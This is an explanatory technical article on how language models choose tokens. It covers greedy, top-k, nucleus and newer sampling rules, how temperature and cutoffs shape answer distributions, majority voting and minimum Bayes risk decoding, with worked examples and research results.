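# Greedy and top-k decoding: how sampling randomness affects the reliability of language model answers

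## How a model picks each token: greedy, top-k and nucleus decoding

A large language model continues a passage by computing how probable each possible next piece of text is. A separate, much simpler procedure, the decoding rule, then uses those probabilities to choose a piece. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while top-k sampling and nucleus sampling draw at random from a shortlist of probable ones. The rule affects how reliable the answers are, because random sampling can give a different answer each time the same question is asked. Greedy decoding can get stuck in a loop, or give a wrong answer without showing that another answer was nearly as probable.

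### From scores to probabilities

The pieces are tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens or hundreds of thousands. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, walk through what happens at a single step. The model converts everything written so far, the context, into a long list of numbers. It then compares that list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary and gets one raw score per token, the logit. Logits have no natural scale and can be negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

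pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1.

In this invented example, the vocabulary has only five tokens and the context is "The bus was". At temperature 1, the exponentials of the five logits are 10, 5, 2.4, 1.6 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives the probabilities in the fourth column.

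| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 2.303 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.744 | 0.343 |
| full | 1.609 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.186 | 0.243 |
| early | 0.875 | 2.4 | 0.12 | 0.043 | 0.168 |
| empty | 0.470 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 0.019 | 0.137 |
| green | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.109 |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to all five would not change them. At temperature 1, "late" is twice as probable as "full". Halving the temperature doubles every gap, which squares that ratio to 4. Doubling the temperature takes the ratio's square root, about 1.4. A low temperature therefore favours the likely tokens more, and a high one favours them less. But temperature never changes the ranking or removes a token. "Green" falls to 0.7% at T = 0.5 but can still be picked, and a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of such unlikely tokens.

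As T approaches 0, all the probability moves onto the top token. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software handles that setting as a special case. In vLLM, an open-source program for running models, a temperature of zero means greedy decoding.

Drawing a token requires one random number between 0 and 1. The five tokens sit end to end along a line of length 1, each occupying a stretch equal to its probability. "Late" runs from 0 to 0.50, "full" from 0.50 to 0.75, "early" from 0.75 to 0.87, and so on. The chosen token is the one whose stretch contains the random number, so a draw of 0.81 gives "early". The random numbers come from an algorithm that starts from a seed. The same seed reproduces the same text as long as the probabilities also stay the same, but they do not always do so on real hardware.

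Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, separates reshaping the token distribution from drawing a token from it, two steps that most explanations don't distinguish. All sampling rules draw in the same way and differ only in how they reshape the distribution, while greedy decoding skips the draw.

The program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the computation again on the longer text. The model computes a different distribution after "The bus was early" than after "The bus was late", so one draw can change everything that follows. The cycle stops when the model produces a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a complete text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the probabilities of all the texts that end in the same answer gives the probability of that answer. Together, these probabilities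 form the answer distribution, from which a person asking a question gets one sample.

### The three rules, step by step

Greedy decoding is the shortest:

1. Find the token with the highest probability.
2. Output it.

Top-k sampling needs a whole number k:

1. Rank the tokens by probability.
2. Keep the first k and set the rest to zero.
3. Divide each remaining probability by their sum, so that they total 1 again.
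4. Draw one token at random from the result.

Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, needs a number p between 0 and 1:

1. Rank the tokens by probability.
2. Go down the list adding up probabilities, and stop as soon as the total reaches p.
3. Keep the tokens counted so far and divide each by that total.
4. Draw one token at random from the result.

In the bus example at temperature 1, greedy decoding always outputs "late". Top-k decoding with k = 3 keeps "late", "full" and "early", whose probabilities total 0.87, and rescales them to 0.575, 0.287 and 0.138. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 also keeps "empty", because the first three tokens total less than 0.9. It rescales the four probabilities, which total 0.95, to 0.526, 0.263, 0.126 and 0.084. The random number 0.81, which gave "early" from the complete distribution, still gives "early" under nucleus sampling but gives "full" under top-k,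 because the rescaled probabilities of "late" and "full" total 0.862.

Setting k to 1 leaves only one token to draw, so *Sampling parameters*, the documentation of one inference engine, lists that setting as equivalent to greedy decoding. Greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token only, so it doesn't always find the most probable text, although people often describe it that way. Suppose "late" has probability 0.50 and its best continuation has 0.3, while "full" has probability 0.25 and its best continuation has 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "late", and its path has probability 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the path through "full" has 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. Beam search gets closer to the most probable text by extending several partial texts at once and keeping the best of them, but it takes more computation.

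The k in top-k sampling is unrelated to the k in two common evaluation measures. Top-k accuracy, often used in image classification, counts a prediction as right if the correct label is among the k highest-scoring labels. Pass@k, often used in programming tests, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k complete attempts passes. Scores on both measures rise with k even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts has a pass@10 of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Top-k sampling with k = 10 produces only one answer, choosing each token from a shortlist of 10.

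### Temperature first or cutoff first

Users often set a temperature and a cutoff together, and the order in which the software applies them can change which tokens it can pick. In the bus example, with a temperature of 0.5 and a nucleus cutoff of 0.9, applying temperature first gives the top two tokens 0.744 + 0.186 = 0.93 of the probability. The cutoff then keeps only those two, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Applying the cutoff first keeps four tokens, and temperature then changes their probabilities to 0.750, 0.188, 0.043 and 0.019. The software therefore picks "early" or "empty" about once in 16 draws if it applies the cutoff first, but never if it applies temperature first.

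Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. At temperature 2, the first four tokens have a total probability of only 0.891, so a cutoff of 0.9 applied afterwards keeps all five, including "green". If the cutoff is applied first, "green" is removed before temperature can raise its probability. Top-k sampling keeps the same k tokens in either order, because temperature doesn't change their ranking.

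No standard sets whether temperature or the cutoff comes first. According to Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, the widely used open-source tools Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp applies the cutoff first by default. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* also describes the cutoff first. In its example, tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-P is 0.5, so the third token is dropped and temperature then governs the choice between the other two. The order of the cutoffs is also a convention, and Aboulalaâ gives the usual sequence as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. So "temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9" does not fully specify a decoding rule, and two people who report those settings may have sampled from different shortlists. Leaving the settings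 alone also selects a decoding rule, which in vLLM's parameter list is a temperature of 1 with no cutoff.

### Why researchers began cutting off the tail

Truncation means removing unlikely tokens before the draw. It came into use because beam search and sampling from the full vocabulary both produced poor text. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) trained models to write short stories from a one-sentence premise. Beam search produced short, generic sentences and phrases repeated from the training data. Sampling from the full vocabulary of about 105,000 words let in very unlikely words, and because such mistakes were absent from the training data, the text after them got worse too. The researchers instead used top-k sampling, drawing each word from the 10 most likely candidates.

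A year later, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured both failures and proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For each decoding rule, they had GPT-2 Large, OpenAI's 762-million-parameter model, continue the openings of web documents to produce 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens each. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also computed perplexity, which measures how hard the text is for the model to predict. A perplexity of 12 corresponds, on average, to a choice among 12 equally likely tokens.

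| Rule | Passages ending in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, 16 partial texts | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling from the full vocabulary | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

Nearly three quarters of the greedy passages ended in a loop. Part of the reason is a feedback effect. Holtzman and colleagues found that, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, each repetition raised the probability the model gave to another. Once the repeated phrase is the top choice at every step, greedy decoding keeps repeating it, while a random draw has some chance of picking something else. More generally, the perplexities show that human writing is much less predictable than the text to which a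 model assigns the highest probability. The paper conjectures that people avoid stating the obvious, so making every word as likely as possible produces text no person would write.

Sampling from the full vocabulary hardly ever produces loops, but its perplexity is nearly twice that of human text, and the samples in the paper drift into gibberish. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but whose combined probability is too high. Top-k sampling does better in the table than the paper's reputation might suggest. With k = 640, it comes about as close to human text as nucleus sampling does on both perplexity and repetition. The better argument for nucleus sampling is that the right number of tokens to keep varies from one step to the next.

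Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still fall into loops years after GPT-2. Roush and colleagues used greedy decoding to test small and medium-sized models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. These models write out long reasoning before answering, and between 50% and 61% of the reasoning texts ended in a loop.

The tail of unlikely tokens exists because the softmax formula cannot output a zero, so even a token that no writer would use in that place gets some probability. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding every token below some probability threshold can guarantee that all the remaining tokens have a nonzero true probability, meaning that they could occur at that point. This guarantee is useful but limited, because a token that could occur in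 human text can still begin a false statement.

Even a small risk of drawing a bad token from the tail adds up over a long text. If each token has a chance ε of being a bad draw, the chance of at least one bad draw in n tokens is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that is about 10% over 100 tokens and 63% over 1,000. It is nearly certain over 10,000 tokens, a length that models often exceed when they write out long reasoning. To keep the total risk under 1% for a text of 1,000 tokens, the risk per token has to stay at about one in 100,000. Aboulalaâ does the same calculation with a tail of 3% and 500 tokens, and gets a probability indistinguishable from 1.

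The calculation assumes the same independent risk at every step, but some positions in a text allow almost no variation and others allow a great deal. It also doesn't measure how much harm a bad token does. An odd adjective in a story may do none, since the model can adapt the text that follows, while a stray character in a computer command can make the whole command fail.

### Fixed and adaptive shortlists

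The right length for the shortlist depends on the context. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a peaked distribution, in which the model has to predict the next word of a sentence explaining that a rainbow results from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. At temperature 1, the token "light" has a probability of 98.3%, "sunlight" has 1.3%, and all other tokens share the remaining 0.4%. Top-k with k = 50 keeps "light" and 49 other tokens, most of them wrong, while nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only "light".

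The distribution can also be flat, as when a story names a new character and 200 first names each have a probability of 0.5%. The same k of 50 discards 150 good names, while the same p of 0.9 keeps 180. No single k suits both cases, because a small k makes the story bland and a large k lets in unsuitable tokens, which rescaling then makes slightly more probable than they were in the model's original distribution. Nucleus sampling adapts because it fixes the share of probability and lets the number of tokens vary.

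Nucleus decoding is weakest at high temperature. At temperature 3, the probability of "light" in the rainbow sentence falls to 34.4%, so the nucleus must include many other tokens to reach 90%. After rescaling, "light" has a probability of 38.2% and "sunlight" 9.0%, so more than half of all draws would finish the sentence with another token.

Nguyen and colleagues proposed min-p sampling as a remedy. It keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability, and they recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1. With 0.1, the threshold for the rainbow sentence at temperature 3 is 3.44%. "Water", at 3.4%, is just below it, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%. In the bus example at temperature 1, the threshold is 0.05, so all five tokens stay, including "green", whose probability is exactly 0.05.

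Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Top-nσ*, set the cutoff on the logits, before they are converted to probabilities. Their rule keeps each token whose logit lies within n standard deviations of the highest logit, and they found that n = 1 works well. The standard deviation, σ, measures how widely the logits of the whole vocabulary spread. For the five bus tokens it is about 0.82, so with n = 1 the rule keeps logits above roughly 2.30 − 0.82 = 1.48, which leaves "late" and "full". Temperature divides every logit by T, which scales σ and each logit's distance from the highest by the same factor, so the same tokens survive at any temperature. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) has the same property. It sorts the logits and looks for a steep drop near the top of the list, measuring each drop relative to the range between the highest and lowest logits.

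Roush and colleagues counted how many tokens each rule keeps. They had ten open-weight models write long texts, applied temperature before the cutoff, and recorded the median number of tokens on the shortlist per step.

| Rule | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

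At temperature 1, most steps offer very little choice. Nucleus sampling keeps a median of 2 tokens, so at half of all steps one or two tokens hold 90% of the probability. The average is much higher, at 73, because at a minority of steps the probability is spread over many tokens. At temperature 2, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 barely restricts the choice of tokens.

The consequences are clearest in software agents, programs in which a model works through a task by issuing commands. At temperature 1.5, agents based on three models of the Qwen3.5 family issued an average of 15 malformed commands per task under top-k sampling and 6.6 under nucleus sampling, compared with 0.08 under top-nσ. For long stories, Roush and colleagues also tried choosing the shortlist at temperature 1 and applying the higher temperature only within it. With this change, text generated under min-p kept its quality up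 to temperature 3. Nucleus sampling improved only partly, because its shortlist at temperature 1 already includes unlikely tokens at steps where many tokens are plausible. This is good evidence that the harm comes much more from the tokens a high temperature lets in than from extra randomness among reasonable ones. Three of the study's authors also helped develop min-p, so the results are easier to trust because they favour a competing rule, top-nσ. At temperature 1 and below, where most people run their models, the choice among these cutoffs made little difference.

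### What every cutoff gives up

These rules all rank the tokens by probability and keep those above a cutoff, differing only in where they put it. This works if every acceptable token ranks above every unacceptable one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that is the case.

They took a half-finished text, forced the model to continue with one particular token, let it complete the text greedily, and had a second model grade the result for grammar, sense and overall quality. A token counted as valid if its completion scored high enough. They repeated this down the ranking to find which tokens were valid. For each possible cutoff, they then computed precision, the share of kept tokens that are valid, and recall, the share of valid tokens that are kept.

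Tokens that led to good text and tokens that spoiled it were thoroughly mixed in the ranking. In one story that began with "In", the top-ranked next token was "2045", which led to a good opening. The token at rank 508 was a pair of Chinese characters and spoiled the sentence. But "Eco-Station" at rank 10,002, "Darth" at rank 35,007 and "cartoons" at rank 42,273 all led to stories that got full marks. A cutoff strict enough to exclude the token at rank 508 also excludes those three, while one loose enough to keep them admits many bad tokens. Adaptive rules such as min-p face the same tradeoff as a fixed k. The pattern held to varying degrees across the model families in the study, which covered 14 models. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but their recall stayed low when precision was held at 0.8.

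These losses also multiply. If a cutoff keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of 20 steps where the text could reasonably branch, about 12% (0.9²⁰) of valid texts remain reachable. Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved more generally that where valid and invalid tokens mix at many steps, any cutoff strict enough to keep whole texts valid must shrink the reachable share exponentially in the number of such steps.

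To measure the practical effect of the losses, they built a filter that allowed only tokens already graded as valid, applied it to the first two tokens of each text, and compared the variety of the results with that under ordinary cutoffs. For each ordinary rule, they used the settings that gave the most variety while keeping at least 80% of the output valid. On a 0-to-1 scale of how much the texts differed in meaning, the filter scored 0.40, top-k 0.33, min-p 0.29, and nucleus sampling and no cutoff both 0.25. The filter's lead is plausible, but the spread around each figure is between 0.11 and 0.15, so these results are weak evidence for the order of the ordinary rules. The grading is also rough, since the second model's verdicts matched human ones about 81% of the time.

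Apart from the ranking problem, the probabilities are far too concentrated on the first few valid tokens. When asked to name a random city, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile", although thousands of other answers were just as valid. Raising the temperature spreads the probability out, but much of it goes to invalid tokens in the tail before it reaches the rarer valid answers.

A simpler task, naming a random US state, separates the two faults because the list of valid answers is known. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested a cutoff that used the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. With this cutoff, Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, named all the states evenly and gave no invalid answers, so it was already ranking valid tokens above invalid ones. Ordinary top-k, nucleus and min-p cutoffs did worse because neither a fixed count nor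 a threshold on the probabilities could locate where the valid tokens ended.

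## From token choices to a distribution over answers

A decoding rule chooses tokens, and many different sequences of tokens can lead to the same answer. For example, a model may solve an arithmetic problem by adding first or by multiplying first and get 15 either way. The probability of the answer 15 is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that end with it, so the most probable answer may differ from the one greedy decoding gives.

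### The probability of a text and of an answer

Call the prompt x and the complete text y, made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to the end token yₙ. The product of the token probabilities is then

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Now let A(y) be the final answer in the text y, for instance the number that follows "The answer is". The probability of an answer a is the sum

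P(a | x) = Σ P(y | x), for all texts y with A(y) = a

These sums form the answer distribution. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2025) defines it separately for each temperature, because changing the temperature changes every factor in the product. A top-k or nucleus cutoff also changes the factors, so a model has a different answer distribution for each decoding rule. The distribution also depends on how A maps texts to answers, particularly whether "15", "15.0" and "fifteen" count as the same answer.

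There are too many possible texts to add up their probabilities one by one. Aboulalaâ calculates that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Sampling avoids the sum, because drawing a complete text and keeping only its answer is equivalent to drawing from the answer distribution. An answer with a probability of 0.7 therefore appears in about 70% of a large number of independent samples. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) call this procedure "sample-and-marginalize". To marginalise is to sum over the variables that aren't of interest, which here means the reasoning before the answer.

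### Greedy text, most probable text and modal answer

In this invented example, a solution has only two steps. The model opens with route 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and then ends with the answer 12 or 15, so there are six possible texts.

| Route | Answer | Calculation | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.40 × 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 15 | 0.40 × 0.4 | 0.160 |
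| 2 | 12 | 0.35 × 0.1 | 0.035 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.35 × 0.9 | 0.315 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.25 × 0.2 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.25 × 0.8 | 0.200 |

Greedy decoding picks route 1, the most probable route, and then 12, the more probable ending of that route. It misses the most probable text, route 2 ending in 15 (31.5%), because route 2 is slightly less probable than route 1 at the first step. It also misses the modal answer, which is 15. All three routes can end in 15, so the total probability of that answer is 0.160 + 0.315 + 0.200, or 67.5%.

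The most probable text ends in the modal answer here, but a small change of wording could make it end in a different one. Suppose the model finishes route 2 with "= 15" half the time and "which makes 15" the other half. Each of those texts then has a probability of 15.75%, so the most probable text is route 1 ending in 12, at 24%, even though the answer 15 still has a probability of 67.5%. Ranking texts by probability puts an answer at a disadvantage when there are many ways to write it.

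The modal answer, 15, may still be wrong, because it is only the answer the model gives most often. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes majority voting as a "mode amplifier" because, with more samples, the vote settles on the modal answer whether it is right or wrong.

### How temperature and cutoffs change the answer

Applying a temperature to both steps of the example gives these results.

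| Temperature | Chance of route 1 | Chance that route 1 ends in 12 | Probability of answer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 69% | 66% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 84% | 52% |
| 0.2 | 62% | 88% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 98% | 23% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature has two opposing effects. It makes route 1 more common and more likely to end in 12, but it also makes routes 2 and 3 more likely to end in 15. At a temperature of 0.5, these effects nearly cancel out. At lower temperatures, route 1 increasingly displaces the other routes, and at about 0.23 the answer 12 overtakes 15. A user who lowers the temperature to 0.2, hoping to see the most common answer more clearly, will therefore find that it has changed from 15 to 12.

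Lowering the temperature can make answers less consistent before it makes them more consistent. In the example, the share of the most common answer falls from 67.5% at temperature 1 to 50% at about 0.23, then rises to 100% as 12 becomes the most common answer. Samanta and colleagues write that lower temperatures make answers more consistent, which is true at the extreme but not always in between.

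At temperature 0, every run gives 12, as long as the computer produces the same logits each time. We can't infer from this agreement how probable 12 was. For example, a model might have eleven possible openings, one with a probability of 10% that always leads to 12, and ten with 9% each that always lead to 15. Greedy decoding would return 12 every time, although the model gives that answer only 10% of the time at temperature 1. Greedy decoding would also return 12 every time if the opening that leads to it had a probability of 99%.

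Cutoffs can raise or lower the probability of an answer. With k = 2, top-k sampling removes route 3 at the first step and rescales routes 1 and 2 to 0.533 and 0.467. The second step has only two options, so k = 2 does not change it. The probability of 15 falls to 0.533 × 0.4 + 0.467 × 0.9, or 63%, because route 3 led mostly to 15. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.85 keeps all three routes, but after route 2 it removes 12, since 15 alone has 90% of the probability. That raises the total for 15 to 71%. Both rules removed only the lowest-ranked option at a step, but the token probabilities at that step were not enough to predict the effect on the final answer.

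### Sharpening tokens, texts or answers

A low temperature does not necessarily make the most probable texts more probable. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) call a version of the belief that it does a common misconception and prove it false. Temperature raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales at every step. Favouring probable texts would require raising the probability of each complete text to some power α and rescaling once, over all texts. Karan and Du call the result the power distribution.

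Temperature and the power distribution rank the routes differently at the first step of the example. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each route, giving 0.40² = 0.160 and 0.35² = 0.123, so route 1 stays ahead. The power distribution with α = 2 squares the probability of each text before adding them up. Route 1 then gets 0.240² + 0.160² = 0.083 and route 2 gets 0.315² + 0.035² = 0.100, which puts route 2 ahead. Squaring before adding favours a route with most of its probability in one text over a route that splits it more evenly. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) explains that temperature does not account for the answers each next token leads to.

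*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) proposes a third method, which adds up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same answer and then raises each total to a power. A power of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, and a power of 5 to a temperature of 0.2. In the example, the three methods give the answer 15 the following probabilities.

| What the power applies to | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 5 | Limit |
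|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each token (temperature) | 67.5% | 66% | 45% | 0% |
| Each complete text | 67.5% | 73% | 82% | 100% |
| Each answer | 67.5% | 81% | 97% | 100% |

As the power grows, temperature sampling converges on the greedy text, sharpening the distribution over texts converges on the most probable text, and sharpening the distribution over answers converges on the most probable answer. If route 2 had the two wordings described earlier, sharpening the distribution over texts would also lead to 12.

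Sampling from the power distribution is hard because the rescaling covers every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it by drafting a passage, picking a random position, regenerating everything after it, and accepting or rejecting the new version based on how probable the two versions are. They report that with this method, models trained without reinforcement learning performed nearly as well as models trained with it, and sometimes better. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such methods fail to sample the power distribution accurately with realistic amounts of computation. The gains may be real, but they are poor evidence of what exact sampling from the power distribution would do.

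Arzhantsev and colleagues compared the approaches on small Qwen3 models. On competition mathematics, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 80.6% of problems correctly from a single sample at temperature 1. Karan and Du's method of sharpening texts lowered this to 76.2%, while an approximate form of answer sharpening raised it to between 90% and 91%, close to the result of majority voting. On a test of Python programming, where a correct program can take many forms, sharpening texts raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score from 84.3% to 89.0%, and answer sharpening raised it to between 90.2% and 93.9%, depending on the settings.

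These figures favour working with answers, but a limit on text length confounds the comparison. The researchers stopped every text at 8,192 tokens, and many texts needed more. When they raised the limit from 2,048 to 8,192, the 4-billion-parameter model's single-sample score in mathematics rose from 29% to 71%. A method that pools 32 lines of reasoning has an advantage under such a limit simply because some of the 32 are likely to finish.

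### Why the most probable text can be a poor output

Greedy decoding can be seen as a shortsighted search for the most probable text, but machine translation researchers found that a better search gave worse output. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a search that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. Every added token lowers the probability of a text, so the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. BLEU, the quality score in the table, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

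| Search | BLEU | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, with only the end token. This was almost always true for sentences longer than 40 tokens. Greedy decoding and beam search worked only because they failed to find the most probable translation.

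The product formula helps explain why the empty text can be the most probable output. A good translation of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7, has a total probability of 0.7²⁰, or 0.08%. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.1% at the first step, the empty text is more probable. Short texts have fewer factors to multiply, and the probability of good long translations is also split among many paraphrases. Stahlberg and Byrne forced the exact search to match the length of the beam search translation on the 48% of sentences for which this was feasible. Both methods then scored 37.0, so length was most of the problem.

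Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the fault lay in searching for the most probable text, which is called MAP decoding. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, in both directions, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On the standard test sentences, all the different translations in a set of 1,000 had a combined probability of only 7% to 9% on average for German, and less than 1% for the other two languages. An empty translation appeared at least once for up to a third of the sentences, depending on the language pair, but where it appeared, it came up only 1.2 times per 1,000 samples on average. So a text can be more probable than any other single text and still almost never be drawn.

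Language models that write general text have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) used exact search to find the most probable response to each of 1,000 instructions for three models with 7 billion parameters. With LLaMA, which was not trained to follow instructions, that response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. With Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to respond to users, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. The prompts that did not produce an empty response from LLaMA were mostly factual questions with a single answer. That fits the explanation above, since such questions leave little room for paraphrase.

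Yoshida and colleagues also showed that better training would not necessarily remove the problem. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad texts. The most probable output of a model that learned these frequencies perfectly would be a bad text, because each good abstract is so rare. Yet random sampling from that model would produce a bad text only once in a trillion draws.

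The most probable text can also be better than a typical sample. If each word of a 100-word story has a 10% chance of a spelling mistake, samples contain ten mistakes on average and only about one in 38,000 has none, while the most probable text has no mistakes. Searching for the most probable text is vulnerable to rare errors that always look the same, while sampling is vulnerable to frequent errors that vary. Low temperatures and cutoffs make sampling less vulnerable to these frequent errors.

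### Choosing the output with the lowest expected loss

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes the whole distribution into account. It needs a loss function L(a, b), which sets the cost of giving the output a when the right output is b. The expected loss of a, also called its risk, is

R(a) = Σ P(b | x) × L(a, b), for all possible outputs b

and the rule returns the output with the lowest risk. The probabilities come from the model itself, so no human answer is necessary. In practice, the calculation uses samples:

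1. Draw a number of complete outputs from the model.
2. Compare each one with all the samples and average the losses.
3. Return the output with the lowest average.

For translations, the loss can measure how little two texts have in common. This matters because sampled translations are often all different, which makes counting identical texts useless. In Eikema and Aziz's tests, all 1,000 samples were different for between 42% and 87% of the test sentences, depending on the language pair. Some samples still resembled the rest much more than others did. An empty translation resembles none of them, so it has a high risk whatever its probability.

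Eikema and Aziz tested minimum Bayes risk decoding with 30 samples per sentence, measuring similarity with METEOR, a score that compares words with those of a reference translation. Averaged over the six translation directions, single samples scored 22.4 on the test sentences, beam search 28.6 and minimum Bayes risk decoding 28.8. Compared with beam search, the method gained 1.7 points for Nepali and Sinhala but lost 2.7 for German. The comparison also favored the method, because METEOR was used both to choose its translations and to score them. In *It's MBR All the Way Down*, Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023) note that the method generally improves most on the measure used to choose, and that it inherits that measure's biases, such as a preference for short sentences. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the samples contain useful information than that this way of choosing is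 better.

Majority voting is a special case. Suppose that a right answer costs nothing and every wrong answer costs the same amount, c. The risk of an answer is then c times the probability that some other answer is right:

R(a) = c × (1 − P(a | x))

This loss is lowest for the most probable answer, called the modal answer. When the probabilities are estimated from samples, the estimated loss is lowest for the answer with the most votes. Bertsch and colleagues point out that if the same loss is applied to complete texts instead of answers, so that any difference in wording counts as an error, the best choice is the most probable text.

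When some errors do more harm than others, the best choice can be an answer that would lose the vote. Suppose 12 and 15 in the three-route example are doses in milligrams. An overdose (giving 15 when 12 is right) does five units of harm, and an underdose (giving 12 when 15 is right) does one. The risk of answering 15 is 0.325 × 5, or 1.63, and the risk of answering 12 is 0.675 × 1, or 0.68. The rule therefore returns 12, even though 15 is about twice as probable. It would return 12 whenever an overdose was more than 2.08 times as harmful as an underdose.

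All of these calculations treat the model's answer distribution as if it gave the true chances of each answer being right. *Task-Aware Calibration* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) first corrects the distribution using questions with known answers. The paper shows that minimum Bayes risk decoding on the perfectly corrected distribution has the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only the model's answer distribution. The correction can reverse a majority vote. Suppose the minority answer turned out to be right 60% of the time on questions where a model split 67.5% to 32.5%. The minority answer would then be the better choice on the next such question, even if both mistakes were equally bad.

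## Choosing greedy decoding or sampling for a single answer

Voting and minimum Bayes risk decoding both need many samples, but most people ask a model once and use the reply. They get either the greedy text or a single draw from the answer distribution. Greedy decoding is usually a little more accurate than sampling for models that give short answers or short worked solutions. It can be much worse for models that write out long reasoning, and some of the largest companies no longer offer it on their newer models.

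### Which settings users can still change

Companies sell access to their models through an API, which receives requests and their settings from a customer's program. Anthropic returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 5 sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default, as it already did for Opus 4.7. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes a similar rule for a later model on Amazon's cloud service. A request must leave temperature at 1 or unset and top-p at 0.99 or unset, and it cannot use top-k. A single answer from these models is therefore always sampled from the model's full distribution or one close to it.

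Such limits can be easy to miss. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many companies' models, drops all three settings for Claude Sonnet 5 without returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A user who requests temperature 0 there gets a normal reply and could mistake it for greedy output.

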